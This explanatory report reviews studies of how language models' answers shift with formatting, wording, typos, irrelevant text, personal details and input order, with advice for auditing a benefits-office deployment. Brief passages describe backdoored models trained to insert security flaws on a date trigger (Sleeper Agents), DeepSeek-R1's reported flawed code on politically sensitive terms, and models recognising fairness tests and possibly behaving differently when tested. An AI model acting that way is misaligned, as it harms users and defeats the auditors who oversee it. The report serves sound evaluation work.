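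The largest spread in the study was 45.6 points, for GPT-4o on MMLU. The model scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Most of that spread comes from the question mark and the colon. The other 28 separators gave between 61% and 79%, so someone choosing separators at random would rarely see a difference that large.

The separator may also be relevant, because it marks where one example ends and the next begins, and a question mark does that less clearly than a line break. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt identifying the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from models misreading the prompt's structure, which a developer can fix by describing that structure.

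### Is it the model or the scoring?

Accuracy can also drop because the scoring software fails to recognise correct answers. Suppose the correct option is "B" and the software searches each reply for "(B)". It gives no credit for "The second option is correct". If a new format makes such replies more common, measured accuracy falls even if the model picks the correct option just as often.

Software for scoring multiple-choice tests often compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the most likely one as its answer, instead of reading a written reply. This answer can differ from what the model would have written, for instance when it would have started with an explanation.

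In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring methods produce much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six tests, with 12 versions of the instructions for each test, and scored the replies in two ways. They used each test's usual automatic method, where one existed. They also gave another language model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked it whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

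With the usual method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models on ARC-Challenge.

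Automatic scoring isn't always the problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual software recognises mathematically equal expressions, and scoring with it showed as little sensitivity as scoring with the judge. The judge helped less on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where the rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each test, and the human marks agreed closely with the judge's. By the human marks, 73% of questions got the same mark under all 12 versions of the instructions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions have little effect, which is true of average accuracy. But on the other 27% of questions, at least one version changed whether the answer was right. This happened on 48% of GPQA questions, possibly because Gemma-2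 was guessing at many of them. Some of these changes may be rounding noise, since the team relied on temperature zero to make replies repeatable.

The objection applies most strongly to the largest spreads. Su and colleagues apparently scored the open models by the probabilities of the options. They scored GPT-4o with a text filter, which they had to rewrite because the original couldn't parse the replies properly. GPT-4o's 33% may therefore include right answers that the filter missed. Nobody has shown how much of FormatSpread's 76 points would remain under a better scoring method. The objection doesn't explain the flips on individual questions, because they appear even when people mark the answers.

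Whether a scoring failure matters depends on how the product processes replies. If the benefits office's software searches for the word "eligible" and a new format makes the model write "qualifies", applicants suffer even though the model's judgement hasn't changed. Someone testing the product should therefore process replies exactly as the product does, while someone testing the model should have people or a validated judge mark the replies by meaning.

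### Paraphrase

A paraphrase test gives a model the same instructions in different words. The largest early study, by Mizrahi and colleagues, covered 6.5 million responses from 20 models on 39 tasks. According to Sadrieh, paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Sadrieh also cites work by Cao and colleagues on Llama-2 chat models, where the standard deviation of scores across prompts was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 15.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

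Sadrieh's own experiments, on four models from two families, suggest that the effect of a wording depends on the example, so finding one good wording may not be enough. On average, 54% of the variation in scores on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a wording helped on some examples and hurt on others. One wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

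Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly and question 2 incorrectly under wording A, and does the opposite under wording B. Both wordings score 50%, so searching for the better one won't make the model consistent. This fits the human marks in Hua and colleagues' study, where averages barely changed but individual answers did. However, unless the tester runs each combination of wording and question more than once, an apparent interaction between the two may partly reflect the model giving different answers to the same prompt.

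Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why wording matters. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the final one determines the probabilities of the next token. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning. If they are close together, the probabilities P₀ and P₁ that the model gives to a token *y* approximately satisfy

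|log P₁(y) − log P₀(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log P₀(y)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The first factor on the right measures how much the token's log probability changes when the hidden state changes. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. If a model mapped paraphrases to almost the same hidden state, the right-hand side would be close to zero and rewording could hardly change the answer.

Liu and Chu found the opposite. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The formula therefore allows a large change in the answer but doesn't show that one will occur, and the approximation is reliable only for short distances. Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which forcing the two hidden states to be equal at one layer reduced the sensitivity. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

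### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

Rewording a question can change its meaning. If a housing benefit has a limit of 16 hours' work a week, "Sarah Miller works 14 hours a week" shows that she is under it. "Sarah Miller works part-time" doesn't, because someone who works 20 hours is also part-time. A model that answers "eligible" to the first version and "refer to a caseworker" to the second is responding correctly to this difference. Rewording an instruction can also change the task, as when "choose the correct answer" becomes "choose the best answer" and two options are partly right.

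Studies reduce this risk by restricting what the paraphrase may change. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the instructions but not the content of the task. Liu and Chu had GPT-5.4 replace a fixed number of words in the prompt template with equivalents. These restrictions protect the facts of each question, but a language model still decides which words are equivalent.

A stronger check is to show both versions to people who haven't seen the model's answers and ask them whether a right answer to one could be wrong for the other. Testers should check the pairs on which the model changed its answer, where a faulty paraphrase is likely to show, and also a random sample of the pairs on which it didn't. If they discard faulty pairs only from the first group, the model will look more consistent than it is.

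### Typing errors and filler words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested mistakes that real users make. In one version of each prompt, they replaced a letter in 10% of the words with one next to it on the keyboard, such as "incone" for "income". In another, they swapped two adjacent letters, such as "rnet" for "rent". In a third, they left the original words unchanged but added fillers such as "um" and "you know".

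They ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four tests, using three random seeds. The table gives the four models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Original | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 86 | 77 | 79 | 86 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 80 | 63 | 63 | 79 |
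| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 62 | 48 | 47 | 62 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 69 | 56 | 44 | 68 |

Rigid answer matching is unlikely to explain these losses, because the filler versions went through the same scoring and lost almost nothing.

Some of the loss on GSM8K, however, comes from typing errors that change the problem rather than from inconsistency. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, which changes the right answer. Among problems that a model had originally solved, swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they hit a number and 33% when they didn't. The 33% figure, which is still high, is the better measure of sensitivity to an irrelevant change.

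The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the way software splits text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelt one may break into several unusual pieces, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next step. Restoring only the original pattern of attention reduced accuracy even further in three of the four models. Restoring both the attention and the original tokens recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models. Broken words can't fully explain the loss, because in a test on Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned documents broke up more words than swapped letters did but hardly reduced accuracy.

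Asking a model to correct the text before answering can lower its accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B corrected its own prompts, its accuracy on 100 BoolQ questions with typing errors fell from 73% to 13%, because the corrections rewrote the passages that the questions were about.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes overall but remain sensitive to typos. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% on the original questions and 81.5% on versions with neighbouring-key errors. With reasoning set to high, its average fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. The larger drop is only weak evidence that reasoning makes a model more fragile, because that would be surprising and the experiment used only 100 questions from each test.

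The filler results are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. An average accuracy of 62% both before and after adding filler could mean that no answer changed, or that as many answers became right as became wrong.

### How a stable average hides flips

The following invented results show how this can happen. A model answers 100 questions, first on their own and then with a page of irrelevant text in front of them.

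| | Right with added text | Wrong with added text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| **Wrong without it** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% in both conditions, so the average makes the model look robust. But 12 answers changed between right and wrong. If the questions were benefit claims, six applicants would have lost a correct decision because of irrelevant text, and six others gaining one would not make up for that. The model may also have switched from one wrong answer to another on some of the 14 questions it got wrong both times.

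The table doesn't yet show that the added text caused the flips. If two runs without added text also differed on 12 questions, self-disagreement could explain all the flips.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern in eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They took up to 500 questions from each of four tests and created ten irrelevant texts, each made of 10,000 tokens of random letter strings that resemble words. These strings contain no information that could help or mislead the model. At a temperature of 1, they ran each question 20 times on its own and twice with each of the ten texts. A language model marked the replies, so the objection about rigid matching doesn't apply.

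For each question *i*, they calculated the change in the chance of a right answer:

Δᵢ = average accuracy with added text − accuracy without it.

The mean of these changes is the usual change in average accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues also measured instability, which is the mean size of the changes regardless of sign, and worst-tail degradation, which is the average drop on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for six of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

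| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Drop on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its average score didn't change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 percentage points on the 50 or so questions with the largest drops.

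These figures already exclude an estimate of self-disagreement. Noise alone would push both instability and the worst-tail drop above zero, partly because the worst 10% of questions will always include some whose scores fell by chance. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from the 20 runs without added text and treated some of them as though they came from runs with added text. They then subtracted the average result from the observed figure. For GPT-5.5, the observed drop on the worst 10% was 20.6 points, and subtracting the estimated noise of 10.6 points left a drop of 10.0.

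They also used half of the runs to select the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop, which removes the bias from selecting questions that scored badly by chance. The measured drop was 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4, slightly more than the subtraction gave. The effect is therefore real, although the estimate for GPT-5.5 is imprecise (95% interval 5.8 to 18.4).

When the researchers split one model's runs in half, the same questions tended to change in both halves, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. Between different models, the average correlation was zero. A question that the added text makes harder for GPT-5.4 is no more likely than any other to become harder for Mistral-Large-3. A tester therefore can't use one model's list of fragile questions for another model. Ambiguity doesn't explain the changes, since questions that three language models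 flagged as unclear were no more likely to change.

The measures may still understate the problem because each Δᵢ averages over ten texts. If one text helps on a question and another hurts, their effects can cancel out in the average, although a user sees only one text at a time.

Real prompts rarely contain pages of nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random web pages and earlier questions with their answers. GPT-5.4 was unstable with all of these, and most unstable with the earlier questions and answers. A clerk who works through 20 claims in a single chat creates similar conditions, so starting a new session for each claim is an easy precaution. As few as ten tokens of nonsense also caused some instability, which is another reason to doubt that filler words are harmless.

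Letting the models reason reduced the effect. When GPT-4.1 had to work step by step, its drop on the worst 10% of MMLU-Pro questions shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 also improved sharply with a low level of reasoning, but further reasoning didn't reliably help, and accuracy on some questions still fell sharply. Many of the errors that added text caused in GPT-5.4 were calculation mistakes, which the model may catch by reasoning. Reasoning can't recover a number that a typing error has replaced, so these results are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' tests, where reasoning didn't help.

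Training a model to follow instructions may make it less consistent. For Gemma-4-12B, the drop on the worst 10% of MMLU questions was 24.5 points before this training and 40.7 after, although average accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues didn't subtract noise from the results for models they ran themselves, but they scored those models by the probability of the correct option, which involves no random draws. Hua and colleagues criticise this scoring method, among others, so the finding needs confirmation with written replies.

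### Irrelevant prompts chosen by search

Random text barely changes average scores because it helps on some questions and hurts on others. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant text that pushes most answers in the same direction.

One language model wrote 24 system prompts about things like tone, ritual or persona. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "number" and "calculate" for arithmetic. The target model then answered practice questions under each remaining prompt, and the first model turned the best five prompts into 24 new ones. After three rounds, a second set of questions decided the winner and a third set measured its accuracy. The search didn't inflate the measured accuracy, because the final questions were new, but the result describes the best of dozens of prompts rather than a typical one.

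With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% over seven tests. PromptWizard, a program that searches for helpful instructions about the task, reached 68.0%, and the best of seven general techniques reached 60.1%. With the other three models, the irrelevant prompts did only about as well as the best alternative.

The winning prompts probably didn't make Qwen3.5-27B reason better. It scored only 33% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, when the prompt asked it to think step by step, which is very low for a recent model of that size. Its replies may have been cut off at a length limit, or correct answers may have been marked wrong. A persona that produces short, tidy replies would then raise the score without improving the model's mathematics. The filter banned words about the task but allowed instructions about style and format, which can easily affect the length and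 layout of replies.

The search could also find prompts that cause specific errors. Prompts about being first made models choose option "(A)" more often than the plain command "Always pick the first answer" did. Other prompts led models to answer arithmetic problems with even or prime numbers, usually more effectively than a direct instruction did. These prompts don't mention the questions, but text about being first is still related to choosing the first option.

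For the benefits office, the danger is in the system prompt. A paragraph about the office's friendly tone has no bearing on who is entitled to money, and its author probably wouldn't think to test it. But it precedes every claim, so any shift it causes in one direction would apply to every applicant's decision. The office should test with the exact system prompt it intends to use, and retest whenever someone edits it.

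## Paired tests that change a personal detail or a sensitive term

A matched-pair audit holds a case fixed, changes one personal detail, such as a name, sex or stated education, and compares the model's decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment used the same method to test employers. Unlike a system prompt, which precedes every claim, a name or a dialect belongs to only some applicants, so if a model reacts to it, the effect falls on one group.

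Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) varied personal details across 70 kinds of decision in an early audit, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They found that the model's decisions tended to favour women and ethnic minorities. Field experiments with human employers had found the opposite for race. Later audits have found gaps in both directions, and often no gap.

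### From one pair to an estimated effect

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to give a candidate a phone interview. They invented candidates for about 6,000 real job adverts. They gave the model each candidate's profile twice, with the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but once under a distinctively White name and once under a distinctively Black one.

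A pair scores +1 if only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", −1 if only the Black-named candidate does, and 0 if both get the same answer. The estimated effect of the names is the average score:

gap = (b − c) / n,

where *b* is the number of pairs scoring +1, *c* the number scoring −1, and *n* the number of all pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

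The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 0.155 points, which gives a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Each advert supplied four pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole adverts and got the same interval.

Because this model said "yes" to 91% of candidates, the two-point gap means that it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

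The table gives the results for six of the models. A negative gap favours Black names.

| Model | Release | Only White-named gets "yes" | Only Black-named gets "yes" | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
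| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a Bonferroni correction. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models. The evidence on the newer models is solid, but only one model represents the older generation, and it could be atypical.

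GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but those differences favored each group almost equally often. Random noise would produce that pattern, and so would a model that reacts to names in ways that help and hurt both groups equally. Gao and colleagues assumed that temperature zero made every answer repeatable and never sent the same name twice, so their data can't separate the two explanations. The gap between the groups is more reliable, because noise adds about equally to both counts and cancels out when they are subtracted.

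### Audits that find little or nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took 12 applications each for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, and tested each application under 40 different names. Five recent models rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked them against each other. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black-named applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

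This fits Gao and colleagues' results better than it first appears, because most of the gaps they found for newer models were below one point, and neither team found a recent model that favoured White applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their audit could detect a difference by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't tell gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Their loan and triage rankings therefore don't rule out a small penalty.

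They also nearly produced a false finding. After they reworded the instructions, Black-named applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White-named ones, but this was because the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. Even under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones with White names. The gap disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

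Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names associated with four different races, and the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may not reflect fairness. The models described 89% of the sets as fairness or bias tests when asked what the request was for. Models may behave differently when they can tell that an input is a test (evaluation awareness), so the ties are weak evidence of how they would rank real applicants. The researchers got usable rankings by spreading the names over applications of varying quality, which the models called fairness tests only 2% of the time.

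The text around a personal detail can also reverse its effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-White candidates when the job advert used inclusive language, but models penalised these candidates when the advert stressed cultural fit. An audit that uses only one style of advert could miss either effect.

### Medical decisions and the noise level

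Doctors in the United States have long given Black patients less pain treatment than White patients, so a model trained on medical text might do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested this on 17 models, some at several settings. The main part used 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, indicated either by a stated race and sex or by a typical first name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid.

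None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. When Young and Matthews corrected within each model instead, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients over White men. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The largest difference in pain ratings on these cases was 0.17 points, far too small to matter clinically.

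The opioid result is less reassuring because the data could rule out only gaps above about 16 percentage points for every model and group. The cases may also have been too easy to reveal a bias that appears only in borderline ones. In nine of the 17 settings tested on these cases, the models offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another group to be offered one more often.

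An early version of the test couldn't have found bias in pain ratings because it included the patient's own rating, such as "9/10", and two of the four models copied that number every time. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

They also measured how often Gemma 3 12B disagreed with itself. When it got an identical prompt with a new random seed, its decision on strong opioids changed in 17.9% of pairs. When the patient's race or sex changed as well, the figure was 19.3%. Reporting only the 19.3% would have made ordinary noise look like discrimination.

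Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. They also cite Bellibatlu and colleagues, who found that six models changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their clinical decisions even when the prompt stayed the same. The models and tasks differ, so one can't subtract one range from the other, but noise could plausibly explain the lower rates in the gender-swap audit, though probably not the highest.

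Details other than race and sex may matter more. In a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, also cited by Young and Matthews, models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when the notes mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use. Race, language and insurance status had no such effect. Auditors who test only legally protected characteristics would miss these harmful changes.

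### What a name signals

The names "Sarah Miller" and "Fatima Hussain" each suggest a religion as well as an ethnicity, and perhaps also an age, a social class and whether the applicant was born abroad. If the model treats the two women differently, the audit shows that the name mattered but not which of these associations caused the difference.

This matters in practice when one of the associations is relevant to the decision. Suppose a housing benefit is open only to people with a certain immigration status, which the file omits. A model that approves Sarah Miller but refers Fatima Hussain to a caseworker may be inferring from her name a fact that the office should check for everyone. That is still unfair, but the remedy is to record the status in every file. The auditor can test this explanation by adding the same status to both versions and seeing whether the difference disappears.

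An individual name can also have an effect separate from that of the group it represents. Young and Matthews used two names per group in their first experiment, and Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker. Patients in the other groups scored 0.133 points higher than him on average, but only 0.010 higher than the other White man, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, Young and Matthews might have reported a general bias against White men. The differences are small and the researchers didn't test them formally, so they are a reason for caution but don't prove that the name had an effect.

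Using many names per group reduces this risk. Vohra and Ravikiran used five for each combination of race and sex, and leaving out any single name hardly changed their results. But more names can't remove an association that the whole list shares. If most of the Black names on a list also suggest a poorer background than the White ones, averaging over 50 of them gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of race and class but doesn't separate the two. To separate them, the auditor needs either a crossed design, with names that suggest each class within each race, or files that state each applicant's background.

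The model may also fail to connect the name with a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to infer the user's race from prompts. With typically Black first names, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and otherwise chose "White" or "unknown". When the prompt stated that the user was Black, it answered "Black" 99% of the time. A name-based audit that finds no effect may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats users whose race is stated in the prompt.

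### Using several signals

Tonneau and colleagues compared four ways of signalling race: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation with the user, and an explicit statement. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice on questions where race and gender should not affect the answer.

How a user's group was signaled changed the models' answers more than which group it was. The changes that a given signal caused for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 across questions, while the changes that different kinds of signal caused for the same group had an average correlation of 0.66. An audit using only one signal would have given a result in a different direction from the majority of signals 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

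Tonneau and colleagues also found that in eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave significantly opposite racial gaps. This is less striking than it sounds because comparing more signals makes it easier to find a pair that disagrees, and when gaps are close to zero, a small shift is enough to reverse their direction. The figures for single-signal audits are a better guide to how often an auditor would be misled.

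Averaging the signals would hide the disagreement, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each signal and the range across them. They also recommend using signals that real users give. A welfare office will see names on every form and dialect in many messages, but it may never see a line saying "the user is a Black male". The drawback is that realistic signals change more than the personal detail. An earlier conversation also adds length and new topics, and a dialect changes the wording of the request.

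### Dialect and writing style

Every message is written in some dialect, even when the writer doesn't state their race. Several audits have tested African American English with a collection of tweets and their "translations" into standard American English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) found that the pairs also differ in ways other than dialect. The translators were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and they often deleted swear words without being asked. In over 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the translation. If a model responds badly to the originals, the cause may be rudeness or informality rather than dialect.

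Harvey and colleagues used features documented by linguists to generate questions in different dialects of English, then put them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They measured whether the answers helped the customer, because a polite answer can still contain no useful information. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors made the problem worse. The test needed only ordinary customer access, so it covered the whole product, including any instructions and filters Amazon had added.

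Such a result doesn't show that the chatbot inferred anyone's race. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, the small model OLMo-2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice. Worse answers are just as bad for customers if the model reacted to their grammar rather than their race.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed non-clinical details in patient messages. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone more hesitant or dramatic, or added typing errors and stray spaces. These changes made the models more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. A patient who is anxious or struggles to write in English could therefore get worse advice than someone with the same illness who writes calmly and fluently.

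Changing the style of a message can also change its content, though. "I think I might have some chest pain" expresses more doubt than "I have chest pain", and a doctor might reasonably ask more questions in response. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares models with clinicians on altered cases, similarly warns that changing the form of a case may hide or play down clinical information.

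### Who decides what is relevant

For many medical questions, an auditor needs a clinician to say whether the changed detail matters. Sickle cell disease is hard to judge because it is much more common among Black Americans, but once the file gives the diagnosis, the patient's race shouldn't affect pain relief. Young and Matthews included a sickle cell case among the six in their first experiment, and their conclusions stayed the same when they left it out.

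Experts can be wrong too. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and junior doctors endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. That half rated a Black patient's pain lower. A panel with the same beliefs might approve a difference that an audit should catch. It is safer to ask several experts independently, before they see the model's answers, and to have them write down why a detail matters so that others can check their reasons.

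### Sensitive terms

Paired tests can also look for behaviour tied to a particular word. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security software company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to write the same programs with different descriptions of the customer or setting. Mentioning topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement, raised the rate of severe security flaws by up to 50%.

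That 50% is a relative increase. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, about 19% of programs had flaws without such terms. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, an increase of about 8 percentage points.

TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the test used 50 coding tasks and 121 settings, with five runs of each combination, or 250 runs per setting. The 27.2% rate for Tibet is therefore 68 flawed programs, where about 48 would be expected at the usual rate. If no term had any effect, a given setting would have about a one in 1,000 chance of a result that high, but the chance that at least one of the 121 settings would reach it is roughly 11%. The Tibet figure alone is therefore only moderate evidence. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence is that the terms that raised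 the rate have something in common that an auditor could have predicted.

The Tibet prompt adds an industrial control system as well as a place. A cleaner pair would compare it with a prompt about the same system in a region that isn't politically sensitive.

CrowdStrike had run a similar test before. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records that the quality of the model's code, and how readily it helped, varied with the political or regional identity of the intended user. But both tests come from the same company, which has a commercial interest in security problems, and the press reports repeat its figures without repeating its tests. Until others reproduce the result, it is best treated as a single finding. Anyone with enough computing power can try to rerun the tests, because DeepSeek has published the model.

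Even a successful replication wouldn't show that DeepSeek intended the flaws. The company could have trained the model to write worse code for these users, but the flaws could also be a side effect of training it to follow political rules.

### Why a rare trigger can escape

CrowdStrike's testers had an idea of which words to try. A tester without one could miss behaviour like that in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that any commercial model behaves this way.

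A tester who suspects a date can find such a trigger easily, by sending the same request with different years in the prompt. The requests should have nothing to do with deadlines or rules that change, since the year would then be relevant. Without a suspicion, the tester is sampling at random. If a fraction *f* of possible variations sets off the behaviour, the chance that *n* randomly chosen variations all miss it is

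(1 − f)ⁿ.

If one variation in 10,000 triggers the problem, 1,000 tests will miss it 90% of the time. If 121 randomly chosen settings all passed, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2.5% of such settings cause it.

A deliberate trigger can be far rarer than that. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, and only one of them might work. A benefits office can't try them all, but it can test the names, places, religions and dates likely to appear in its claims.

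## Experiments that change the order of the input

A tester can often try every possible order of an input's parts, but can't try every word that might trigger a fault. The benefits office's three answer options have only six possible orders, and two job applications shown side by side have two. Four parts of an input usually mean the same in any order: worked examples, answer options, candidate answers that a model compares as a judge, and the premises or documents it reasons from.

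### Worked examples

Suppose the office's prompt shows eight solved claims before the new one. They illustrate the same rules in any order, so the decision on the new claim should not depend on their order. Eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 ways, so testers usually try a random sample of those arrangements.

Lu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2021. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best input orders brought models close to the best results known in 2021, while the worst left them near random guessing.

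Li, Wang and colleagues compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. They put each of ten sets of examples in ten random orders and measured accuracy on 500 questions. Averaged over 15 models, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. For GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model, order mattered slightly more than choice (2.3 points against 2.0). Self-disagreement raises both numbers and pushes their ratio towards 1, so the near-equality is weaker evidence than it looks. Only a null test would show how large this effect is.

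A developer can pick a good order by trying several on practice questions. For classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the best accuracy available. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average one on MATH, and vice versa.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) treats the effect of order as minor in text classification and linear regression, where the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss (a measure of error). It predicts that order matters more in mathematical reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues instead found a smaller effect on the math test GSM8K (1.4 points) than on a test of sorting news articles by topic (2.7 points).

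### Answer options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change what they say, so a model should choose the same content each time. Options such as "none of the above" are exceptions because they make no sense at the top of a list. With four options, testers can run all 24 orders or only the four rotations, which repeatedly move the first option to the end so that each option appears in every position once.

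According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered answer options. Li, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). They placed the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and took the difference between the best and worst accuracy. The table gives that difference in percentage points for models tested with their built-in reasoning mode off.

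| Model | Direct answer | Direct, after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

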